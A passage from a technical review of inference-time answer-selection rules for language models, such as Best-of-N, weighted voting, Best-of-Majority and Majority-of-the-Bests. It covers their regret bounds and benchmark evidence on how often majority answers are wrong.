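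Di and colleagues turn this weakness into a lower bound. If an overrated answer has probability p and its score is too high by d, it adds p·d² to the mean squared error. For a given ε_RM, d can therefore be as large as ε_RM/√p, so rarer answers can be overrated by more. But the answer also has to appear among the N samples, so p can't be much smaller than 1/N. Setting p to about 1/N gives a regret of about ε_RM·√N. With k submissions, the overrated answers have to fill all k places, so together they need a probability of about k/N. Theorem 4.2 states that if C* ≥ 2k and N > C*, there is an instance on which Best-of-N has

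regret = Ω(min(1, √(N·ε_RM²/k))).

The proof uses 2k overrated answers rather than k. With only k, every one would have to appear, which would weaken the bound by a logarithmic factor.

Unlike the voting instance, this one changes with N, because the most damaging probability for an overrated answer depends on how many samples the rule draws. But once N is large compared with k/ε_RM², a single instance with worthless overrated answers serves as a counterexample for every larger N. Best-of-N can therefore fail with enough samples for any nonzero ε_RM, so it isn't scaling-monotonic either.

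Best-of-N still has a useful guarantee if N is not too large. An answer can only win if it appears, so its chance of winning is at most N times its probability under the base model. The mean squared error on the returned answer is therefore at most N·ε_RM², and the average error at most √N·ε_RM. With one correct answer, this gives

regret ≤ (1 − 1/C*)^N + ε_opt + √N·ε_RM,

where ε_opt is the reward model's error on the correct answer. The first term shrinks as N grows and the last one increases. Huang and colleagues prove a more general bound of this kind and show that N of about C*·log(1/ε_RM) balances the terms, for a regret of order √(C*·ε_RM²) up to a logarithmic factor. Apart from that factor, no rule can do better in the worst case. When good answers are more varied and the base model covers them only on average, their guarantee for Best-of-N is weaker, of order ε_RM^(2/3), and they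 prove that tuning N can't improve this rate.

### Pessimistic selection

Best-of-N uses N both to find good answers and to limit the damage from overrated ones. Huang and colleagues separate these roles in a rule they call InferenceTimePessimism. It samples an answer from the distribution

π(y) = π_ref(y) × max(0, (r̂(y) − λ)/β),

where the user sets β and the program chooses λ so that the probabilities add up to 1. This distribution maximises the expected score minus β times a chi-squared penalty, which measures how far the new probabilities depart from the base model's. In practice, the program estimates λ from the N samples. It then goes through samples one at a time and accepts each with a probability proportional to its multiplier, max(0, (r̂(y) − λ)/β).

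On the instance with the overrated answer, λ is about 0.499 when β = 0.05. The correct answer's multiplier is 9.8, which raises its probability from 0.1 to 0.98. The overrated answer's multiplier is 10, but its probability rises only from 0.001 to 0.01. More samples bring the program's output closer to this distribution, so they don't give the overrated answer more chances to win.

Huang and colleagues prove that the regret is of order √(C*·ε_RM²) if β is about ε_RM/√C* and N is at least of order √C*/ε_RM, up to logarithms. The rule is scaling-monotonic, but the best β depends on C* and ε_RM, which the user doesn't normally know. If β is too large, the rule favors high-scoring answers too weakly. At β = 0.1 on the original instance with exact scores, it returns the correct answer only 60% of the time and the rival the other 40%.

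In Huang and colleagues' experiments, the pessimistic rule mostly helped when the reward model was weak. With Phi-3-Mini as the base model and 8,192 samples per question on GSM8K, Best-of-N with the smallest reward model lowered accuracy by 5.6% relative to a single sample, while the pessimistic rule raised it by 0.9%. With the largest reward model, Best-of-N raised accuracy by 13.1% and the pessimistic rule by 12.4%. The comparison is tilted towards the pessimistic rule, because it used the best β while Best-of-N used all 8,192 samples. Huang and colleagues suspect that the rule's gains were often insignificant because the rewards were right-or-wrong. Under their theory, well-tuned Best-of-N should be near-optimal in that case.

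*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026), a later paper that shares an author with theirs, is more favourable to Best-of-N. Sriraman and Block measure success by win-rate, the probability that the chosen response beats a fresh sample from the base model, with ties counting half. They measure the reward model's accuracy by how often it ranks pairs of responses correctly. Under these definitions, Best-of-N with a well-chosen N is optimal, and the chi-squared rule can be arbitrarily worse than a simpler regularised version of Best-of-N that they propose. They agree that ordinary Best-of-N gets worse when N is too large, and prove that their version does not.

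*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) adjusts the degree of pessimism for each prompt. It uses the sampled scores to estimate how densely responses cluster near the maximum. The rule behaves more like Best-of-N when few responses score that high and becomes more cautious when many do. The paper reports better results than fixed rules on mathematics, multiple-choice and human-preference tests.

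### How Best-of-Majority works

Best-of-Majority, the rule that Di and colleagues propose, uses frequency only to decide which answers are eligible. It

1. samples N answers and computes each distinct answer's share of the samples,
2. discards every answer whose share is below a threshold α, and
3. submits the k remaining answers with the highest reward scores, or all of them if there are k or fewer.

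They use the threshold because a reward model was trained on few examples of answers that the base model rarely produces, so its scores for them are less reliable. Above the threshold, extra frequency gives an answer no further advantage.

The theory sets α = 3/(4C*), or 0.075 when C* = 10. On the voting instance, the filler, the rival and the correct answer all have probabilities above 0.075, so with enough samples all three remain and the correct answer wins on its score. The overrated answer, at 0.001, doesn't get through. The table shows how often each rule returns the correct answer:

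| Samples | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N, exact scores | 65% | over 99.9% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| Best-of-Majority, exact scores | 65% | 79% | 99.7% | nearly 100% |
| Best-of-N, one overrated answer | 65% | 90% | 37% | under 0.01% |
| Best-of-Majority, one overrated answer | 65% | 79% | 99.7% | nearly 100% |

Because of this protection, Best-of-Majority needs roughly 700 samples to be right 99% of the time with exact scores, compared with 44 for Best-of-N. Best-of-N needs the correct answer to appear only once, while Best-of-Majority needs its share of the samples to be reliably above 0.075, which takes many samples when its probability is only 0.1.

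Best-of-Majority is scaling-monotonic, which rules out failure in the long run, but an extra sample can still make it less accurate. With 13 samples, an answer that appears once has a share of 0.077 and remains a candidate, so the rule is the same as Best-of-N and is right 75% of the time. With 14 samples, one appearance is a share of 0.071, which is too low. The correct answer then has to appear at least twice to remain a candidate, and accuracy drops to 42%.

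### The regret bound and its proof

Theorem 5.1 bounds the regret of Best-of-Majority with α = 3/(4C*). With the constants from the proof, the bound is

regret ≤ ε_opt + 2√(C*·ε_RM²/k) + 5C*·e^(−N/(32C*)).

The last term is the chance that the threshold keeps the wrong set of answers. The set is right if it includes the correct answer and every answer in it has a true probability of at least 1/(4C*). The correct answer's probability is 1/C*, so the threshold removes it only if its share of the samples falls a quarter below its expected value, which is unlikely by Chernoff's bound.

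Excluding rare answers is harder because there may be any number of them, so a union bound over all of them could be useless. Di and colleagues put the rare answers into at most 4C* groups, each with a total probability of at most 1/(2C*). If a rare answer's share reaches the threshold, so does its group's share, so the proof only has to bound the probability that each group's share reaches the threshold.

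Suppose the run goes well but the correct answer isn't among the k submitted. Then each submitted answer has a score at least as high as the correct answer's, so its true reward can be lower only by ε_opt plus the error in its own score. Call these errors Δ₁, …, Δ_k. Since each submitted answer has a probability of at least 1/(4C*),

(Δ₁² + … + Δ_k²)/(4C*) ≤ ε_RM².

The average of the squared errors is at most 4C*·ε_RM²/k, so at least one answer has an error of at most 2√(C*·ε_RM²/k). One such answer is enough because the regret depends only on the best submitted answer. A large reward-model error on one rare answer may barely raise ε_RM, but large errors on k frequent answers would raise it substantially.

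If N is at least 16C*·log(k·C*/ε_RM²), the last term of the bound is at most of the same order as the second. The constants are loose. For C* = 10, the bound is above 1, and therefore uninformative, until N reaches about 1,250, but Best-of-Majority is already right 99.7% of the time on the instance above with 1,000 samples.

No other rule can improve on the order of this bound in the worst case. Di and colleagues prove this with 2k answers that each have probability 1/C* and a score of 1. One answer is truly worth 1, and the others are worth 1 − δ, where δ = √(C*·ε_RM²/(2k − 1)) makes the mean squared error exactly ε_RM². Since all the answers have the same probability and score, no rule can tell which is best. Averaged over the 2k possible choices of the best answer, a rule that submits k answers misses it at least half the time, so its regret is at least δ/2 for at least one of those choices.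 A similar construction shows that the ε_opt term is also unavoidable. Best-of-Majority is therefore minimax-optimal, meaning that its worst-case regret is within a constant factor of the lowest possible.

For k = 1, though, Best-of-N with an ideal N already comes within a logarithmic factor of the same bound. The advantage of Best-of-Majority is that taking too many samples doesn't ruin it. For k > 1, Di and colleagues leave open whether the regret of Best-of-N can also shrink in proportion to 1/√k.

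The threshold also helps on right-or-wrong questions. Weighted voting with w(r) = r is scaling-monotonic on these questions, but it needs ε_RM to be below 1/C*. For Best-of-Majority to return a wrong answer, the score errors on that answer and on the correct one must add up to at least 1. With unlimited samples, every wrong answer above the threshold has probability at least 0.75/C*, so returning one requires a mean squared error of at least 0.43/C*. Best-of-Majority therefore can't return a wrong answer in this limit if ε_RM is below 0.65/√C*. For C* = 100, this bound is 0.065, compared with 0.01 for weighted voting.

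### Setting the threshold

The right threshold depends on C*, which is unknown in practice. If α is above the correct answer's probability, more samples make the rule more likely to discard that answer. With α = 0.12 on the voting instance, Best-of-Majority converges to the rival and has the same regret of 1/2 as the weighted vote.

Setting the threshold α too low is less harmful. The part of the error bound that comes from score errors grows in proportion to 1/√α, so halving α raises it by about 41%. But as α falls much further, the rule gradually becomes Best-of-N again. On the instance with the overrated answer, any threshold below 0.001 eventually makes the rule select that answer.

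A developer who uses one α for a whole benchmark loses the correct answer on every question where its probability is below α. The rule also needs answers that repeat. If all N outputs are different, as with essays, each has a share of 1/N, and the rule discards all of them once N exceeds 1/α. *From Curiosity to Caution* describes an alternative for such cases that lowers the scores of unfamiliar responses without counting repeats. It proves that this method improves on Best-of-N in a simplified mathematical setting, which it does not present as a realistic model of language or rewards.

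### Experiments with Best-of-Majority

Di and colleagues sampled answers from Qwen3-4B-Instruct and scored them with AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model trained for mathematics. They drew 2,000 samples per question on GSM8K and 500 on MATH-500 and AIME 2024. The voting baseline was a plain count, so the experiments don't compare Best-of-Majority with reward-weighted voting. These are the accuracies for one and ten submissions:

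| Rule | MATH-500, k = 1 | k = 10 | GSM8K, k = 1 | k = 10 | AIME, k = 1 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | 86.4% | 90.0% | 82.7% | 93.0% | 36.7% | 60.0% |
| Best-of-N | 83.6% | 90.0% | 83.6% | 93.3% | 53.3% | 73.3% |
| Best-of-Majority, α = 0.003 | 86.0% | 90.0% | 85.3% | 92.7% | 56.7% | 73.3% |
| Best-of-Majority, α = 0.005 | 86.8% | 90.2% | 85.3% | 92.4% | 53.3% | 70.0% |
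| Best-of-Majority, α = 0.015 | 87.4% | 89.8% | 86.2% | 91.2% | 50.0% | 60.0% |

On MATH-500 with one submission, Best-of-Majority scored between 86.0% and 87.4%, depending on the threshold. At the best threshold it solved five more of the 500 problems than majority voting, and at the worst it solved two fewer. Even if the best version had corrected five of majority voting's errors and made no new ones, a two-sided sign test would give a p-value of 0.06, so the experiment can't show that Best-of-Majority is better than voting on this benchmark.

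The lead over Best-of-N is larger, at 12 to 19 problems, and most of it comes from a very mild filter. With 500 samples, a threshold of 0.003 removes only answers that appeared once, and this alone raises accuracy from 83.6% to 86.0%.

AIME 2024 shows the opposite pattern, though it has only 30 problems. With one submission per problem, voting solved 11, Best-of-N 16, and Best-of-Majority 15 to 17 depending on the threshold, so using the reward model clearly mattered but the threshold made little difference. With ten submissions, Best-of-N solved 22 problems, while Best-of-Majority with the highest threshold solved 18. Removing other answers cannot push a correct answer out of the top ten by score, so the filter must have discarded the correct answer itself on at least four problems.

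The GSM8K percentages all correspond to whole numbers of problems out of 341, so they appear to come from a subset of the 1,319-problem test set. In its best result with one submission, Best-of-Majority solves 12 more problems than plain voting. With ten submissions, it does slightly worse than plain voting at every threshold in the table.

Di and colleagues tried five thresholds on the test problems and don't describe choosing one on separate data. The best threshold differs between benchmarks, and picking it afterwards makes the rule look better than it would to a user who had to choose in advance. In a separate test on AIME, they varied N from 100 to 2,000. At N = 100, where a threshold of 0.005 removes nothing, they used α = 0.015, and for larger N they used 0.005. From 200 samples on, Best-of-Majority did better than both other rules and stayed fairly steady, while Best-of-N tended to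 get worse.

These results agree qualitatively with the theory, but the sample sizes are far too small for the theorem to apply. A threshold of 0.005 corresponds to C* = 150, and at that value the bound on regret stays above 1 until N reaches about 32,000.

### Majority-of-the-Bests

Another way to combine the two signals is to run Best-of-N many times on smaller sets of samples and vote over the winners. Rakhsha, Madan and colleagues (2025), in *Majority of the Bests*, observed that the result of Best-of-N often depends on luck. On about 175 of 500 mathematics questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, Best-of-64 was right between 10% and 90% of the time. If the correct answer is the most likely winner, a vote over repeated runs will find it more reliably than one run.

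Drawing fresh samples for each run would take a lot of compute, so the rule reuses the same N samples. It draws m of them at random with replacement, records the answer with the highest score, and repeats this thousands of times. This procedure, the bootstrap, requires m to be much smaller than N. If m equals N, the top-scoring sample appears in about 63% of the draws and has the highest score in each of them, so the rule returns the Best-of-N answer.

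The procedure amounts to a weighted vote in which the weights depend on rank. If no scores are tied and the samples are in order from lowest score to highest, the i-th sample wins a draw with probability

(i/N)^m − ((i − 1)/N)^m.

With N = 128 and m = 11, the top sample gets 8.3% of the total weight, and a sample in the middle of the ranking gets about a thousandth as much. The weights depend only on the order of the scores, so adding a constant to every score doesn't change them, whereas it does in ordinary reward-weighted voting.

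On the voting instance with exact scores, the correct answer becomes the most likely winner once m is at least 7. Rakhsha and colleagues found that setting m to √N works nearly as well as the best choice, and m = 7 then requires 49 samples. On the other instance, the overrated answer becomes the most likely winner only when m reaches about 700. Best-of-N reaches that point at about 700 samples, but Majority-of-the-Bests with m = √N needs about 480,000. The rule delays the failure but doesn't eliminate it, so it isn't scaling-monotonic. Keeping m fixed would prevent the overrated answer from becoming the most likely winner, but the rule would then fail, like a vote, when the correct answer is too rare to be the most likely winner among m samples.

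The experimental evidence is broader than for Best-of-Majority. Rakhsha and colleagues tested three base models, two reward models and five benchmarks, and their rule consistently improved on Best-of-N in 25 of the 30 combinations. These are the results for Qwen2.5-3B with the reward model GRM and 128 samples, where the last column uses a rule that chooses m automatically:

| Benchmark | Best-of-N | Majority voting | Reward-weighted voting | Majority-of-the-Bests |
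|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 64.0% | 66.4% | 67.5% | 70.0% |
| MMLU-Pro, mathematics | 66.1% | 65.6% | 64.4% | 69.3% |
| MMLU-Pro, chemistry | 49.0% | 52.5% | 53.1% | 56.5% |
| GSM8K | 81.0% | 80.4% | 81.3% | 82.9% |
| CommonsenseQA | 77.7% | 76.2% | 54.9% | 77.4% |

Weighted voting may have done very poorly on CommonsenseQA because it added up raw scores, whose zero point is arbitrary. On MATH-500, where weighted voting worked well, Majority-of-the-Bests led it by 0 to 2.5 points across the six pairs of base and reward models.

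Majority-of-the-Bests does worst relative to Best-of-N when the reward model is accurate but the base model seldom finds the right answer. Best-of-N then benefits from searching all N samples, while Majority-of-the-Bests searches only m at a time. And if the most likely winner is wrong, voting makes that wrong answer more likely to be selected, whereas a single run of Best-of-N might still be right by chance.

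### Other rules from 2026

Some newer rules adjust how much frequency counts without removing the trade-off. *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026) gives each answer the score s + w·log f, where s is a judge model's rating, f is the answer's frequency and w is a constant. The paper uses this score to train a model that answers questions about images, but the score could also rank answers directly. That ranking would match a weighted vote with weights e^(s/w), so a sufficiently frequent answer could still beat a better one.

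*When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (Sakai, Song and Larson, 2026) describes a selection rule that needs no reward model. The rule divides 128 samples into 16 groups of eight, and each group votes for its most common answer. The less a group's members agree, the more of its vote it passes to other groups with similar reasoning. On the 12,032 test questions of MMLU-Pro, this raised the accuracy of a small Qwen3 model from 40.7% to 42.2%. At least one group picked the right answer on 44.7% of the questions, so no way of choosing among the groups' answers could have exceeded that accuracy. The comparison somewhat favors the new rule because the baseline counted ties between groups as errors.

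*Best-of-Evidence* (2026) checks parts of the candidate answers to medical questions about images and uses the results to rerank the answers. In four comparisons, it was 0.26 to 0.58 percentage points more accurate than a plain vote. Its method of choosing what to check did clearly better than random choice on only one of the benchmarks.

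## How often the most frequent answer is wrong in practice

With enough samples, majority voting fails on every question where the base model's most probable answer is wrong. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) measured how often voting does harm on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. He drew 64 samples per question from two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B. He explored 47 of the questions, then preregistered his predictions before analysing the other 151.

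### Most questions get worse while the average improves

The results for all 198 questions were:

| Model | One sample | Vote over 64 samples | Questions where voting lowered accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.2% | 36.9% | 56.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 27.3% | 31.3% | 65.7% |

Bahuguna predicted that voting would lower accuracy on at least a third of the 151 held-out questions. Voting lowered accuracy on 60.3% of them for Qwen and 65.6% for Llama.

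Voting can lower accuracy on most questions and still raise the average, because the typical loss is smaller than the typical gain. Suppose that on six questions out of ten, a model is right 15% of the time and its most frequent answer is wrong. With enough samples, voting lowers accuracy on these six from 15% to zero. On the other four, the model is right 70% of the time, and voting raises accuracy to 100%. Average accuracy rises from 37% to 40%.

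On a question with four options, voting over unlimited samples can lower accuracy by at most 50 percentage points compared with a single sample, because a correct answer with more than half of the probability always wins the vote. Voting can raise accuracy by almost 75 points, because a correct answer with just over a quarter of the probability can win if the other three options share the rest evenly. The largest changes Bahuguna observed were close to these limits, with losses of up to 47 points for Qwen and 46 for Llama, and gains of up to 66 points for Qwen and 70 for Llama.

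The share of questions that voting harms leaves out those the model never answers correctly, where the most frequent answer is wrong but voting can't lower accuracy. The error rate of the 64-sample vote is a better estimate of how often the most frequent answer is wrong. It was 63% for Qwen and 69% for Llama.

Llama's result is the weaker evidence, because its single-sample accuracy is barely above the 25% expected from random guessing. If a model favoured a random option on each question, its most frequent answer would be wrong 75% of the time. GPQA also uses wrong options designed to be plausible, which makes a model more likely to choose the same wrong option in most samples.

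### Why confidence signals missed the bad votes

A developer could avoid the losses by voting only where it helps. Bahuguna used the answer key to pick the best number of samples for each question, from 1 to 64, which raised accuracy to 48.6% for Qwen and 44.0% for Llama. These figures are several points too high because he chose the numbers and measured the accuracy on the same samples. He then looked for a signal he could use to choose the number without the answer key.

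The first was agreement. His rule drew eight samples and returned their most common answer if at least 75% of them agreed. Otherwise it took a vote over 64 samples. Its accuracy was 36.8% for Qwen and 31.2% for Llama, almost exactly the same as always voting, and it used 40 to 46 samples per question on average. The rule was unlikely to be more accurate than voting because it returns a most frequent answer in either case.

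Agreement among samples was a poor guide to correctness. On the 59 questions where at least three quarters of Qwen's samples agreed, the vote was right 52.5% of the time. On the 35 such questions for Llama, it was right only 28.6% of the time, slightly less often than on the questions where agreement was lowest. Bahuguna considers this failure unexplained. Agreement measures how concentrated the answer distribution is, and a distribution can be just as concentrated on a wrong answer as on a right one.

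The second signal was token entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Bahuguna averaged it over each solution's roughly 602 tokens, only one of which was the answer. In a subset of samples, the average was 0.2232 with the answer token and 0.2237 without it, so it mostly reflected how predictable the prose was. A rule based on this average left Qwen's accuracy on the held-out questions at 31.8%, the same as for a single sample or a full vote.

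The third signal uses only the answer token. It is the margin between the log-probability of the letter the model wrote and that of the next most likely letter. Bahuguna measured it for Qwen on 69 questions he had not examined before. Even samples that disagreed with the most common answer had a median margin of at least 20.4, or odds of more than 700 million to 1. He infers that the reasoning has already determined the answer before the model writes the letter, so the margin shows as much certainty in dissenting samples as in the others.

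Across all 198 questions, 82.0% of correct samples had a margin above 10, compared with 76.2% of incorrect ones. But when Bahuguna compared correct and incorrect samples for the same question, the difference was −1.4 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −5.0 to 2.1. The margin gives some information about which questions are easy, but he detected none about which of several conflicting answers to trust. He did not build a selection rule from the margin, and he notes that it might still be useful in a more complicated rule.

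Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested more signals as voting weights on eight open models and five benchmarks, with eight samples per question. None of the 280 combinations of method, model and benchmark was significantly better than a plain vote after a correction for multiple tests. The weighted and plain votes gave the same answer in 98.5% of cases, and when they differed, the weighted vote was right 56.3% of the time. Taubenfeld and colleagues did need fewer samples when they weighted votes by confidence, but such savings can correspond to accuracy gains too small to detect with a few hundred questions.

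Althoubi also found that the meaning of a signal can depend on whether the same model reasons before answering. In a predictor that combined six signals, a high log-probability for Qwen3-8B's answer counted in the answer's favour when the model answered directly, but against it when the model first wrote a long chain of reasoning.

### Overriding the vote

*When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* covers 150 competition mathematics questions and three open reasoning models with 8 to 30 billion parameters. The majority vote over 16 samples was right 78.4% of the time, and the correct answer appeared among the samples 87.7% of the time. A perfect selector choosing among those samples could therefore gain at most 9.3 percentage points, by correcting 43% of the wrong votes (confidence interval 32% to 56%).

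To gain more than that, a method has to produce new answers. The study collected eight additional responses per question and replaced the vote only if enough of them agreed on a different answer. The additional responses were further reasoning by the same model, programs that the same model wrote and the researchers ran, or reasoning by a second model. These are the net changes in accuracy, in percentage points, with the results for a second model averaged over three pairs of models:

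| Source of the eight responses | 5 must agree | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Further reasoning, same model | +0.7 | +0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Executed programs, same model | +2.1 | +2.6 | +2.5 | +1.7 |
| More accurate second model | +8.6 | +5.0 | +3.2 | +0.3 |
| Less accurate second model | −1.2 | −0.7 | +0.2 | +0.5 |

Further reasoning rarely changed the voted answer. When five responses had to agree to override a vote, about one vote in a hundred was overridden. In 60% of the cases where the original vote was wrong, the new responses did not agree on any answer, and in another 31% they agreed on the same wrong answer.

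When five programs had to agree, they corrected 2.81 votes per 100 and introduced 0.67 new errors. Requiring six to agree removed all the new errors and still corrected 2.59 votes per 100. A separate test with gpt-oss-20b suggests that running the code matters. In one setting, running the programs raised accuracy by 3.3 points, while asking the model to predict what the same programs would print led to no overrides. But the overrides from running the programs involved only five different questions.

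When five responses had to agree, a more accurate second model corrected 9.04 votes per 100 and introduced about 0.4 new errors. A less accurate second model introduced more errors than it corrected when five or six responses had to agree, although the confidence intervals for its net effect include zero at every setting.

Adding a better second model to the vote can raise accuracy considerably, but a developer could do about as well by using that model alone. Adding responses from Qwen3-30B to the 8-billion-parameter model's vote raised accuracy from 69.6% to 83.6%. A vote over the same eight Qwen3-30B responses alone scored 84.0%.

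### How wrong answers concentrate

Voting tolerates many errors if they are scattered. Althoubi measured how scattered they are by the probability that two different wrong samples for the same question give the same answer. If a question has n wrong samples and n_a of them give the wrong answer a, this is

Σ_a n_a(n_a − 1) / (n(n − 1)).

For five wrong samples, of which three agree and the other two are unique, it is 6/20, or 0.3.

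Turning on reasoning in Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B raised this probability on all five benchmarks for both models. For Qwen3-8B, it rose from 0.38 to 0.51 on MATH-500 and from 0.65 to 0.77 on GPQA Diamond. Each model has the same weights in both modes, so different weights can't explain the rise. Reasoning also makes the models right more often, so the set of questions with errors differs between modes. When Althoubi kept only the questions with at least two errors in both modes, the probability still rose in all nine comparisons with enough data.

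Despite this concentration, reasoning reduces the number of questions on which a wrong answer can win the vote. The share of questions where fewer than half of the samples were right fell from 36.9% to 13.6% on average. On GPQA Diamond it fell only from 47.0% to 33.9% for the 8-billion-parameter model, so the wrong majority answers that Bahuguna found also occur in models with reasoning.

Changing how samples are drawn can also make the most frequent answer wrong. Power sampling raises the probability of each complete solution to a power α > 1 and rescales the results to sum to 1, which favours the solutions that were already most likely. Suppose a model reaches the correct answer through three solutions with probability 0.12 each and a wrong answer through one solution with probability 0.22, with the remaining 0.42 spread thinly over very many other solutions. The correct answer is the most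 frequent, with probability 0.36. With α = 2, the thinly spread solutions become negligible, and the correct and wrong answers have weights of 3 × 0.0144 = 0.0432 and 0.0484. Their probabilities rise to about 0.47 and 0.53, so a majority vote over many samples now picks the wrong answer.

Yang, Sun and Ma (2026) found in *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* that power sampling can raise the correct answer's average probability while making voting less accurate. They tested three models of 4 to 9 billion parameters and approximated power sampling with α = 4 by reweighting eight ordinary samples per problem. In one representative case, the correct answer's average probability rose from 0.433 to 0.464, but its average lead over the strongest wrong answer fell from 0.132 to −0.072. Vote accuracy fell for all three models on both the mathematics and the physics benchmark, with the largest drop being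 18.5 points, from 34.1% to 15.7%. Two of the three models improved on programming problems, where the consensus was chosen by a different method.

This problem doesn't show up in pass@k, which depends only on the total probability of being right. A developer who judged power sampling by pass@k, or by the accuracy of single samples, could conclude that it helps and then get worse results from voting. Yang and colleagues avoided the large losses by weighting solutions according to their rank in likelihood, with little extra weight for those at the very top.

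Using different models spreads errors out only if the models make different mistakes. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, measured how much 38 models from 20 providers differed by compressing pairs of their responses to open-ended prompts, on the idea that responses with a similar structure compress better together than apart. After they corrected this measure for length and character frequencies, pairs of models that differed more shared somewhat fewer wrong answers on ten unrelated benchmarks.

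They then picked the 200 most diverse groups of five models and compared them with equally capable groups. Under a rule that answers only if at least three of the five models agree, the diverse groups gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions instead of 12.7, and 72.4 correct ones instead of 71.6. Diversity therefore prevented about one in ten of these shared errors.

### Letting a model read the candidates

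An outvoted answer may come with better reasoning than the winner, and a model shown the candidates might pick it. In one of the override study's additional tests, the larger gpt-oss-120b was shown each problem and chose among the five leading answers from the 8-billion-parameter model. At one setting this raised accuracy by 4.9 points on the test questions but lowered it by 1.1 points on the development questions. In another test, on GPQA Diamond, the 8-billion-parameter model saw the candidates and solved the question again. Its new solutions unanimously favoured a different answer in only 13 of the 353 sets of samples that qualified for correction, and they corrected an error in all 13.

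*PoTRE* tests larger models on the 2,500 expert-level questions of Humanity's Last Exam. One of its components generates eight candidate answers and has a model judge them, so it can be compared fairly directly with a vote over eight samples. The full system runs this component alongside three others, and a final model reads their four answers and explanations before choosing one.

| Model | One sample | Vote over 8 | Judge reading 8 candidates | Full system |
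|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 35.4% | 39.1% | 36.8% | 39.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 36.9% | 39.0% | 41.9% | 44.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42.2% | 46.2% | 48.4% | 49.9% |

The judge did better than the vote for the two stronger models and worse for the weakest. The prompts differ between the columns, so the judge's reading of the candidates may not explain the whole difference. The full system's advantage is even harder to explain, because its components also generate different candidates. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, at least one component was right on 1,399 questions, and the final model chose correctly on 1,248 of them.

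Voting still works very well when a strong model's errors are scattered across different wrong answers. On ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of 120 visual puzzles, a vote over 16 samples from Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 80.0%, compared with 59.2% for a single sample and 78.3% for the full system.

### Evidence from frontier models

The GPQA and power-sampling results come from models with at most 9 billion parameters, and the override and reasoning experiments used open models with at most 32 billion. There is less evidence on frontier models, but their most frequent answers to hard questions are often wrong too. On Humanity's Last Exam, a vote over 16 samples was wrong on 54% of the questions with Gemini 3.1 Pro and 60% with Gemini 3 Pro.

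Strong agreement is also unreliable in larger models. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that at least 80% of gpt-4.1's samples agreed in 77% of the GPQA results, and that the majority answer was wrong in 48% of these high-agreement results. Althoubi cautions that the samples came from runs submitted by students on a course, with no record of the exact model versions. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) found that high-agreement answers from the same model family were 42% to 83% accurate, depending on the model and benchmark.

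*When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) tested GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on financial questions, each reworded several times. According to Bahuguna's summary, the models were right on about nine questions in ten, but 60% of their errors persisted across most of the rewordings. The two model families shared these persistent errors 3.5 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. Voting samples repeated answers to the same question, whereas this study varied the wording, so its figures don't directly give the error rate of a vote.

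*MortarBench* (2026) gave models two versions of the documents for each question about a mortgage application. Gemini was 10.7 times as likely to get the second version wrong if it had gotten the first wrong, and GPT-5.5 was 6.8 times as likely. The paper attributes most errors to consistent false beliefs. These ratios alone don't establish that, because they would also be high if some questions were harder than others and the models gave a different wrong answer each time.

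*Disagreement-Based Cross-Model Routing for Implicit Video Question Answering* (2026) reports that a vote over three Gemini samples scored 77.4%, compared with 78.5% for a single call. The paper found the same misreadings of a scene in two or more of the three samples.

Voting can improve accuracy only slightly when frontier models are already nearly always right. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, tested eight reasoning models on the American law school admission test. On 1,037 questions from past tests, the five strongest scored between 97.2% and 98.8% with a single sample, and drawing five samples made no meaningful difference.

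### How closely these cases match the theorem

Di and colleagues' hard instance for plain voting requires a wrong answer twice as probable as the correct one. Bahuguna's data include many such questions. On 28 of the 198 questions, at least three quarters of Qwen's samples gave the same wrong answer, making it at least three times as frequent as the correct one. The same was true of Llama on 25 questions.

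The theorem's result on weighted voting also requires wrong answers that receive partial credit. If the wrong answers on those 28 questions received half credit, a vote with w(r) = r would choose them even with exact scores. But wrong answers receive no credit on GPQA or on the competition problems in the override study, so exact scores would prevent the failure there.

The geometry experiments of Yue and Qu come closer because they weighted votes by a verifier's scores. Going from 8 to 16 samples raised the share of problems with a correct answer among the samples by 8.6 percentage points, but it raised the weighted vote's accuracy by only 0.1 points. This resembles the theorem's prediction that extra samples stop helping, although their verifier was far from exact.

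Partial credit could matter even for questions with a single right answer if the reward also covered the reasoning. Yue and Qu had GPT-5.4 check 195 geometry solutions that ended in the correct number, and it classified only 12 as supported by the given facts. Human reviewers agreed with all 20 verdicts they checked. However, about 12% of GPT-5.4's objections concerned details of the figure that the text description didn't fully determine.

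*PoTRE* includes one benchmark with real partial credit, a set of 300 difficult finance tasks that a language model grades against a list of weighted criteria. Voting over 16 samples lowered the average score for all three Gemini models, with Gemini 3.1 Pro falling from 0.271 to 0.242. These were plain votes over long answers grouped by meaning, so they don't test weighting either. None of these studies tested the theorem directly, which would mean having a model write programs, scoring each one by the share of tests it passes, and weighting the votes by those scores.
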